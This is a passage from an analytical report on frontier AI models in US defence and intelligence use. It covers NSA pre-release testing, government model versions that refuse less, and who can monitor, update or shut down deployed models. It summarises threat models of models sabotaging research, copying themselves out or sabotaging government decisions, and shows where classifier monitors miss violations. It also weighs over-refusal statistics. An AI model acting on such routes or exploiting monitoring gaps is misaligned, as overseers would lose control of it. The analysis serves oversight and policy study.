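Another project could give a model authority over how information is classified. On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported that a small-scale deployment would begin within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. These decisions first determine how secret a piece of information is, and until now only specially designated officials have made them.

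The phrase "authoritative reference" could mean two things. ACME might be a catalogue of decisions that officials have made, with AI helping them search and draft, in which case the model would have influence but no authority to decide. Or ACME might set the classification itself, with people reviewing only unusual cases. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's question about which models it would use, and it is unclear whether they include a frontier model.

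The volume of work favours the second arrangement. Checking the department's backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages at one minute a page would occupy nearly 1,200 people for a working year, so if ACME processed the backlog, reviewers could probably look only at samples. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could correct many human errors, since officials often classify too much. He also warned that AI might misclassify material faster than people do, and that the department might share the material before anyone caught the mistake.

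Classification determines which people and networks may receive a document. A model that set classifications would therefore control access for everyone else, including other models, without needing tools that look dangerous.

The Army has a similar plan for software. Its Project Gatekeeper, which speeds up the accreditation of vendors' products, went live on 23 October, and frontier models are due to power its security tests soon, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). If officials mostly accept the results, the model will strongly influence which programs the Army runs. A flaw it misses could open a path into systems the model itself cannot reach.

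### Compared with access inside a developer

Developers differ in the privileges they give their models. Anthropic reported in February that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and generating data. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and SiliconANGLE reported that staff were also using an unreleased model heavily.

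| Part of privilege | Documented government use | A developer's own use | Government compared with developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Intelligence, operations, diplomatic cables | Code, research and training data | Different, and at least as sensitive |
| Tools | Mostly search, analysis and drafting | Writing and running code | Less |
| Network position | Air-gapped, but near command systems | Near model weights and computing clusters | Different |
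| Standing authority | A person approves strikes and reviews drafts | Agents do long tasks with little approval | Less |
| Weight | Commanders rely on summaries and plans | Engineers rely on code | Similar, with graver decisions |

The clearest difference is in standing authority. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on Anthropic's August risk report, listed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) noted that monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use on sensitive clusters. No public account describes a government model with comparable freedom, though secrecy makes this weak evidence that none exists.

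The two settings also differ in how easily people can check the output, which makes the same degree of trust riskier in government. An engineer can run and test code, though a well-hidden flaw may get through. A commander can't test an assessment of an enemy's intentions this way and may learn whether it was right only from later events.

CSIS raised the possibility that the government or Palantir uses coding agents to write Maven's own software, though neither has confirmed this. Such an agent could alter the program that carries strike orders, and its access would be close to what models have inside an AI developer.

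### Whether it matters that agencies do not build successors

Models deployed in government are mostly not used to build the next generation of models. According to Harper, James Mazol said in September that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, and that secure computing power is one of its biggest problems.

Anthropic's February risk report lists eight routes to catastrophe, which give a rough idea of how far this weakens the analogy with internal use. Five involve sabotaging AI research, planting hidden flaws in code to benefit future models, or corrupting those models' training data. A model can't take any of these five routes at an agency that only runs a finished model. In two others, a model copies itself out of the company or keeps running inside it without permission. Both would be harder on an air-gapped network with scarce computing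 power. The eighth, "decision sabotage within major governments", requires information and influence but no access to training.

The count of routes suggests that the analogy fails for the risk researchers stress most, a flaw that passes from one model to the next and grows, but holds for harm that a model does directly to the organisation using it. The count does not show how likely each route is. Anthropic defines the risk in a way that fits both settings, as a model with powerful access "within an organization" tampering with that organisation's systems or decisions. An agency that runs an unreleased model, as the National Security Agency reportedly has, could have one as capable as a developer's while giving it far less access to AI research.

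A fault can also spread inside an agency without passing from one model to another in training. Staff share agents with their teams, Transportation Command's tools went to other commands, and one model may serve most of Maven's users. This spread is more limited than inheritance between models because officials can withdraw a tool or replace the model, whereas a fault passed to a successor in training could survive both measures.

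Government deployments are not completely separate from training either. Stanley said the Pentagon would customise commercial models with its own data and build its own models where necessary, Defense One reported. The department is also asking Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of government-owned data centres that contractors would operate. If the department trains models there on classified data, and uses existing models to write the code or prepare the data, those existing models will have a role in training new ones. That role is now the clearest difference in privilege between government deployments and a developer's internal use.

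## Whether governments use older models or the newest ones

The age of a model matters because some of the feared catastrophes require abilities that only the newest models have. By the time an agency installs an older model, many people may also have used the public version and reported its faults. If government use always lagged a year behind public use, it would add little to the risks that depend on capability. Other harms depend less on capability. A wrong intelligence summary could mislead a commander whichever model wrote it, and an older model will probably make more such mistakes.

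### Why classified networks lag

Separate hosting, authorisation and contracts slow a new model's arrival on a classified network, and hardware can delay it further. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a shortage of top-tier chips was especially acute for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had not set aside enough money in past years for facilities to house the chips. The agencies ran their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. If a model needed newer chips than such a facility had, it could not run there until the chips arrived, even if it had every approval.

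Without installation dates from the Pentagon, outsiders cannot calculate how many months pass between a model's public release and its arrival on classified networks. The best dated example comes from unclassified work. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, and federal customers could use it in August through a service that already had the government's standard cloud authorisation, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The other known dates measure different intervals, but they give some idea of the pace:

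| Case | Starting point | In government use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in an unclassified federal service | Public release, July 2026 | August 2026 | About 1 month |
| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | Work on the product began, February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| ChatGPT and Grok in Maven | Pentagon announced agreements, 1 May 2026 | By September 2026 | Roughly 4 months at most |
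| Mythos Preview at the National Security Agency | Anthropic's staff first had it, 24 February 2026 | By 19 April 2026 | Under 2 months, with no general release |

Much of the delay may occur only once. OpenAI took more than six months to bring ChatGPT to a military portal where it had no product, but only about a month to add a new model to a service that was already authorised. If classified services work the same way, their delays should shrink now that several developers have models on those networks. They may still exceed a month, because someone has to bring each new version into a closed network and check it there.

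Even a short lag in adopting new models can matter, because some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. On that estimate, an agency using a three-month-old American model has roughly the abilities of the newest Chinese one. Such a model is well short of the frontier but far more capable than any that governments had a year earlier.

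### Agencies with early access

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the US government, has had some models much sooner. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations. Anthropic's own staff had received the model 54 days earlier, so the agency got it less than two months after they did.

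Parts of the NSA also had Mythos 5, a later version, in June. They lost it after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, three days before the order. So some NSA analysts had the restricted model at about the time the public got its less restricted counterpart. The administration later lifted the order.

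In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." This was in line with a June presidential memorandum that called for faster adoption of AI across national security. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA had or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a company-run service, installing a copy inside a government environment, or testing the security of classified networks. An agency can therefore use a new model through the developer while its classified networks still run an older one.

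Allied governments have also received specialised models. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that the company was giving NATO's core institutions "advanced cybersecurity models" to protect allied networks. The title of Tucker (2026), *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, makes a stronger claim. NATO gets the models through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, which also serves agencies in France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine. NATO therefore probably has restricted models that other vetted users also have, which makes this weaker evidence that governments get models before release than the NSA's use of Mythos.

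NATO uses up to 300 billion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) a month, which is well beyond a small trial. The total includes both input and output, so it may count the same text many times if agents reread it. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, also reports that two EU cyber agencies reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models and other tools. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. In NATO's Crossed Swords exercise, participants built agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge.

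All these examples of early access come from cybersecurity. They do not show that targeting staff or intelligence analysts get unreleased models, and ordinary GenAI.mil users certainly have not received them. But in cybersecurity, a small advance in capability can greatly increase the possible damage, so a few dozen specialists with the newest model could matter more than a million office workers with an older one.

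### Government testing before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sees unreleased models for a different reason, which is to test them for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with American government testers, so the agreements brought the number of developers to five.

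Testers may need a version with weaker safeguards, because when a model refuses a request, they can't see what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions giving vetted experts models both with and without guardrails as one reasonable form of graded access. However, a version with weaker safeguards would be more dangerous than the commercial product if it leaked or an agency used it in its operations.

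The public learns little from these tests. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the NSA a central part in testing. Under The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the scheme has four parts:

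1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

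The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does, so the government's lead over ordinary users could be much longer than a month.

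The scheme's threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. The White House also told developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the tests or the start date. It still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, where a published law sets out the AI Office's power to demand access to models. Developers and outside experts can challenge how officials apply that law more easily than they can dispute a secret threshold.

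The American scheme may also be less than voluntary in practice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported in December that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which he did not name. If he is right, the government already runs something close to an approval process, whatever the order rules out. The June action against Anthropic had shown developers that the government could restrict a model after launch, which gave them a reason to cooperate beforehand. RUSI notes that early cooperation may also help a company win government contracts.

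### Where testing becomes use

An agency tests a model to learn about the model, and uses it operationally to get output for its own work. This distinction is easy to apply to a chat assistant, because nobody needs the essays it wrote during a test, but much harder to apply to hacking, because a successful test produces a usable way into a real system.

Mythos is the clearest example. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April CAISI was testing it and the NSA was using it, while CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, had no access. But some of the NSA's use was a kind of test, of which Defense One reported two accounts. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that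 the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. On either account, the NSA learned what Mythos could do and which of its own systems needed repair.

The NSA has also used Mythos to see whether it can find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Defense One. This could be an evaluation of the model, but if it involves the real networks, the results would also show where to attack them. Small Wars Journal noted that it is unconfirmed whether the agency has used Mythos in offensive missions.

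The executive order does not clearly separate testing from use either. It lets developers attach conditions to the government's "use" of a model during the 30 days, but does not limit that use to testing. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the access as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had a broader purpose in mind, calling it "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access to models that could help with hacking and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). To keep testing separate from use, the framework would need rules on who may keep the results and whether officials may act on them, but any such rules are not public.

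Cryptography makes the distinction even less clear, because developers' own tests have produced findings that matter to the NSA. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that they had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

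The joint statement did not mention a pause. Soon after, Reuters cited two anonymous sources in reporting that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. It reported that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had been at a near standstill since November. VandeHei also described the request but was unsure whether every company had complied. When Reuters asked, OpenAI referred it to the joint statement, and Anthropic and Google did not respond. The statement and the Reuters report can both be true, since a company could stop looking for new weaknesses while still protecting those it had found. However, the statement contains a hint of disagreement, since it endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

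The NSA is also considering requiring that it see any significant code-breaking findings first, according to Geo News. It is unclear whether this would be a formal rule or who would enforce it. The NSA could then benefit from a developer's newest model without running it, so the age of the models on the agency's own networks would be a poor guide to the capabilities available to it.

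## Refusals and safeguards in models made for government

Government versions of a model can also differ from the public one in what they refuse to do. Defence staff ask about bombs, spies and targets as part of their jobs, and a model trained for the public will refuse to answer some of those questions. Developers have responded by changing the models, the filters around them or the terms of the contract. People tend to call all of these "guardrails", so a report that a company has loosened its guardrails could refer to any of the three.

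### Refusals, the safety stack and alignment

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. This behaviour is part of the model, so every copy has it, including one on an air-gapped network.

The safety stack is the set of safeguards that run alongside a model. It may include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them. Engineers can adjust the stack without retraining the model, or install the model without the stack.

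Alignment concerns both what a model does in the tasks it accepts and which tasks it declines. A misaligned model pursues goals or acts in ways that its developer and user did not intend.

If an analyst asks a commercial model to translate an intercepted message about building a roadside bomb, it might refuse. A version trained for this work translates the message accurately. It refuses less, but it is not misaligned, because it does what the analyst and the developer wanted. A model that refuses every question about bombs could still be misaligned, for instance if it slanted its intelligence summaries towards an outcome nobody had asked for.

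Reducing refusals still removes a barrier to misuse. If an official asked the translation model to use phone records to identify who had been talking to a journalist, it might comply where the commercial model would have refused. The model would be doing what the official intended, and the harm would come from the request.

A usage policy sets rules for customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids customers to develop software for targeting or to use Claude for battlefield management. The company monitors for violations and can suspend accounts, but there may be no technical safeguard to stop a violation as it happens.

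Much of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned rules of this kind. Vincent reported that the department demanded unrestricted use for "lawful purposes". An anonymous post on longform.social quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Removing such a constraint from a contract does not change which requests the model refuses.

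### Why national-security staff want fewer refusals

The consumer version of ChatGPT refused a request to help prioritise drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. Refusing is sensible when the user is a member of the public, but it is no use to an officer whose lawful job is to plan strikes.

Less violent work has the same problem. Analysts who track human traffickers or watch for signs of an invasion have to read about crimes and weapons. A partial refusal could be worse for them than an open one, because if a model left the passage on nerve agents out of a summary, the reader might never know the passage existed.

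A model is also badly placed to judge whether a military request is lawful. That may depend on intelligence, orders and legal advice that the model has not been given. The armed forces also have lawyers and commanders who are responsible for the decision.

Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. Staff who draft travel forms and procurement papers there should seldom need a model that discusses killing, so the argument for providing one is much stronger for classified mission systems.

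It also supports removing only some refusals. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff send 10,000 requests, of which ten are abusive and the rest are lawful.

| Version | Lawful requests refused | Abusive requests refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 500 | 9 | 5.09% |
| Model tuned for lawful military work | 10 | 9 | 0.19% |
| Model that refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |

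The tuned model eliminates 96% of the refusals and still blocks nine of the ten abuses. Eliminating the last 19 would allow ten more lawful requests, but also the nine abuses it still blocks. A customer who asked only for the lowest refusal rate would choose the model that refuses nothing.

Developers cannot neatly separate lawful requests from unlawful ones. A request to map a foreign spy's contacts may look the same as a request to map a journalist's, especially if the user describes the journalist as a spy. Some loss of protection is therefore likely even when a developer means to permit only lawful work.

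### Claude Gov and Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic publicly listed fewer refusals among the improvements in Claude Gov, its models for government, but limited the claim to work with classified information. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the models could run in top-secret settings, where a model that refused to work with classified documents would be of little use.

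Anthropic gave no refusal rates or examples. The change may only teach the model that a "secret" stamp is normal in this setting, or it may also affect what the model will do with a document's contents, since classified ones often concern weapons and surveillance.

Anthropic has loosened its contract terms further than it has publicly described loosening the model. In June 2024, it announced its first exceptions for selected government agencies, which allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

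By early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company had largely agreed to the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use" and held out only for bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In a public statement before the lawsuit, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, these two exceptions had not held back the military's use of its models. If that is right, the bans have done little to limit analysts' work. But the Pentagon objected partly on principle, and a limit that had not yet affected the military's work could still matter in a later war.

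### What OpenAI and Google have said

OpenAI presented its own approach as the stricter one. The day after signing its agreement for classified networks, it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), in which it denied supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It retained "full discretion" over its safety stack, which it would run itself in the cloud, and said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national-security work.

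These promises cover both the model and the stack, but they allow a version that refuses less. A model can have safety training and still accept far more military requests than the public product does. The word "key" also lets OpenAI decide which safeguards are essential.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that other AI companies had "reduced or removed" their guardrails in national-security deployments and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no company and offered no evidence, and it was criticising competitors while defending a disputed deal of its own. It most likely meant Anthropic, since Claude was then reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems and OpenAI compared its own contract favourably with Anthropic's. Claude Gov refuses less, which fits "reduced", but nothing public shows that Anthropic removed its safeguards.

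Google's agreement came two months later and requires the company to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to wording quoted by 9to5Google. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's discretion over its own stack. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the terms "shameful" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

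The quoted clause does not specify how far the adjustments may go, or even whether they must loosen the filters. Some adjustment is unavoidable, because a filter built to stop the public from discussing attacks would also stop a military planner. Turner's criticism is stronger when applied to the procedure. Under OpenAI's published terms, OpenAI decides on each change to the stack, whereas under Google's, the customer can ask for a change and Google has agreed to help.

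### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published contract documents it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One of them, modification P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 contract, required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national-security problems. It defined these as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

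The government's account of the document changed several times, as The Intercept described:

1. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received bore a draft marking.
2. A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed and executed version.
3. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
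4. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure. He promised a full account and then stopped replying.
5. Days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the "correct document" would follow, with no definite date.

OpenAI's denial was firmer. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon had proposed the clause in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's statement is narrower than Evans's because it does not rule out an expired contract that contained the phrase or an active one with equivalent wording.

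The agreement of 27 February, which extended OpenAI's work to classified networks, has a section on Mission Models under the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text under it. The released version therefore doesn't show whether the definition had been removed by then, as OpenAI says, or was still there.

Public procurement records do not include the new wording of OpenAI's contract either. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists an extension to June 2027 and a $1 increase in the contract's potential value, which is evidence that officials modified the contract.

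The Pentagon's request for the clause is well established, since OpenAI itself attributes the clause to the department. OpenAI also clearly signed a document accepting some version of P00003, but whether that version contained the clause is unresolved. OpenAI's denial could be true and its signature genuine if the parties signed a later text under the same number. The lawyer's first confirmation is perhaps only weak evidence against this explanation, because the lawyer may have trusted the label on the Pentagon's file. The final text would settle the question, but it does not appear to have become public by early December 2026.

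The final text would still not show how the delivered models behave. OpenAI could have trained a version that rarely refuses even if no contract required it, and "minimal" sets no measurable limit. Evans told The Intercept that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its announced red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Nobody has published a test comparing the classified versions with the public ones.

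Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former systems safety engineer at OpenAI, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards" on the model. Her reading goes beyond the definition, which mentions refusals but not classifiers or monitoring. Her worry is still reasonable, because the definition makes no exception for unlawful requests and the papers do not describe the "problem sets". A contractor paid to minimise refusals would have had a reason to remove useful refusals along with the rest.

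Khlaaf also objects that private firms now make decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility, including which guardrails should constrain its forces, so she is not asking companies to set stricter limits on their own. In her view, the Pentagon loses a safeguard if its models have no trained refusals, but relying on a company to choose those refusals hands that company part of the Pentagon's duty. Rules written by lawmakers would avoid both problems. They would still need technical enforcement, and trained refusals are one of the few methods that work without a person watching.

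### Training on defence data

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of material. It can teach a model military vocabulary or an uncommon dialect. It can also unintentionally make the model refuse less often, if the model learns to treat requests about weapons as routine.

It is unclear how much defence data has gone into the government versions. Anthropic said Claude Gov is better at interpreting intelligence and defence documents, but it did not disclose the training material.

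Under the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, all four developers could receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Pentagon hoped this exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Refinement may mean fine-tuning, but it could also mean better instructions or software around an unchanged model.

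OpenAI has promised not to train its "public or commercial" models on data from GenAI.mil, which keeps military secrets from reaching other customers. The promise does not rule out using the data to train a model that only the government receives, although OpenAI has not said that it does this.

### Whether published safety tests cover the government versions

Developers publish a model's test results in a system card. A developer's safety framework is its policy on which dangers to test for and which safeguards a model needs before release. Both are less useful if an agency runs a version of the model that differs from the one the developer tested.

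Test results on a model's abilities, such as hacking, should carry over fairly well from the commercial version to the government version unless the extra training targeted those abilities. Refusal results carry over worst because the developer set out to change refusals. It is hard to know how well misalignment results carry over, since a small amount of further training may leave a hidden tendency in place or create a new one.

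Anthropic said Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement gave no results. Claude Gov could have scored differently on those tests, since a model built to refuse less would presumably do worse on a test that counts refusals. OpenAI's post on its classified agreement describes safeguards but gives no test results. Neither statement is detailed enough to show whether a public model's system card also applies to the government model.

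Anthropic told the court that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and that it was not confident Claude would work reliably or safely in such warfare. Tests designed for commercial models may therefore miss the most dangerous military uses. Removing a refusal makes this gap more serious, because the model will then attempt a task that nobody has checked it can do well.

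In 2024, Anthropic's government exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model with a higher grade would have needed a new decision. The government clause in the current *Usage Policy* does not mention a grade. It lets Anthropic tailor terms where it judges that the contract's restrictions and "applicable safeguards" are adequate, though individual contracts may be stricter.

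The government does some testing of its own. A former defence official told Nextgov that before a model joins GenAI.mil, the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could break into the model's environment or the model could escape from it. The second check addresses misalignment, which refusal rates would not reveal. The Pentagon also relies on the developers for warnings, since the 2025 contracts scheduled exercises in which the companies would forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf called that a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessment instead.

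### Compared with the low-refusal models inside developers

Some companies keep "helpful-only" models for research, which comply with any request. The government versions that developers have described are more limited. Claude Gov refuses less when working with classified material, and OpenAI has ruled out supplying models without safety training.

Commercial customers can get looser safeguards too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* offers adjusted safeguards to approved users through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. A security company in the cyber programme may get help that the public cannot, because Anthropic has checked who it is and what it does. On the public evidence, Claude Gov is more like the models these users get than like a helpful-only model. The Mission Models in the disputed clause would have been closer to helpful-only, because "national security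 use cases" covers far more than one speciality.

Government models also differ from helpful-only models in their purpose. When a helpful-only model produces an attack plan in a laboratory test, a researcher records the result and nobody carries out the plan, whereas a military planner asks for a plan in order to use it. A government model could therefore refuse more requests than a helpful-only model and still contribute to greater harm.

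## Who can change, restrict or stop a model after delivery

Refusals and filters protect people after delivery only while someone can maintain them and step in when they fail. Control over a deployed model consists of four powers:

- **Seeing its use** is the ability to read requests and answers, or at least records of them.
- **Updating** is the ability to replace the model or change the software around it.
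- **Limiting** is the ability to prevent certain uses through training, filters, permissions or a contract.
- **Switching off** is the ability to end the model's operation, for one user or for everyone.

A limit set only by contract is weak unless the developer can see how the customer uses the model, because otherwise the developer may not learn of a breach and so cannot respond to it.

### Three hosting arrangements

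When a developer runs a model in its own cloud, every request passes through its systems, so the developer can keep logs, change a filter overnight or close an account. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to US export controls, according to Techdirt's *Dario amodei stories*.

A developer loses most of its power to change, restrict or stop a model when the model runs on a customer's air-gapped network. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin described what happens after Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. It also cannot patch the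 model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new version, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving it for operations. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

A device in the field, such as a drone with its own computer, may be out of contact with everyone. The unit that launched it may have to wait for its return to read the logs or install a new version.

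| Power | Cloud the developer runs | Customer's air-gapped network | Device in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| See use | Developer, as far as the contract allows, and customer | Customer and its contractors | The unit that operates it, often only afterwards |
| Update | Developer | Developer trains a new version, customer decides whether to install it | Customer, once the device reconnects or returns |
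| Limit | Developer through filters, customer through permissions | Customer through permissions, developer only through earlier training and the contract | Whoever set the limits before it left |
| Switch off | Developer or customer | Customer | The unit, if it has a working link |

An agency with an air-gapped copy of a model holds nearly every power over it. But unless the agency has the right and the means to retrain the model itself, it has to accept what the developer trained into the model until a new version arrives.

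Where several companies share a deployment, the contracts between them determine who holds each power.

### OpenAI's layered design

In its February 2026 agreement for classified networks, OpenAI tried to keep some of the control that Anthropic lacked. The company hosts its models only in the cloud and runs and updates its own classifiers there. Engineers with security clearances work alongside government users, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", though OpenAI did not explain what that involves. It ruled out deployment on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, because that might allow a model to power an autonomous weapon. On 2 March it announced added language against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys. It also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate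 agreement.

OpenAI claimed that this design would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. Classifiers can partly do this. For example, one could flag an official's request for a list of people who had attended a protest. But the red lines concern how people use the model's output, and classifiers only check the text itself. An analyst could ask for a harmless-looking summary of phone records and paste it into a surveillance system that OpenAI cannot see. Cloud hosting is also an incomplete barrier to autonomous weapons, because a model in a data centre can still send instructions over a network, although delays and lost connections make this less practical.

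Compliance with the contract also depends on facts that rarely appear in a prompt. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and from "intentionally" spying on Americans. To check compliance, OpenAI would have to know which rules applied, whether a person had really made the decision and what the user intended.

The number of requests adds to the difficulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff send a million requests a month and 100 of them cross a red line. A classifier that caught 90% of the violations and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other requests would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which 90 would be real. Cleared reviewers could check that many, but they would often need to know the mission to tell a real violation from a false alarm. They would also never see the ten violations the classifier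 missed, so such a system cannot verify that no violations occurred.

OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation was that it "could" terminate the contract. In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that they did not get to weigh in on whether particular military operations were good or bad, according to a partial transcript reviewed by CNBC and quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. This is consistent with having cleared staff check for banned uses, which is different from approving operations, but it leaves them with a narrow role.

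OpenAI should be able to see more of how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic could. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly answered that he did not know whether Claude had been used in a particular strike. His answer is believable because, according to the court record, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. OpenAI staff with security clearances might be able to learn from the logs whether their model was used in a strike, though secrecy rules could prevent them from telling colleagues without clearances.

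### What Anthropic refused to accept

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. While these bans were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

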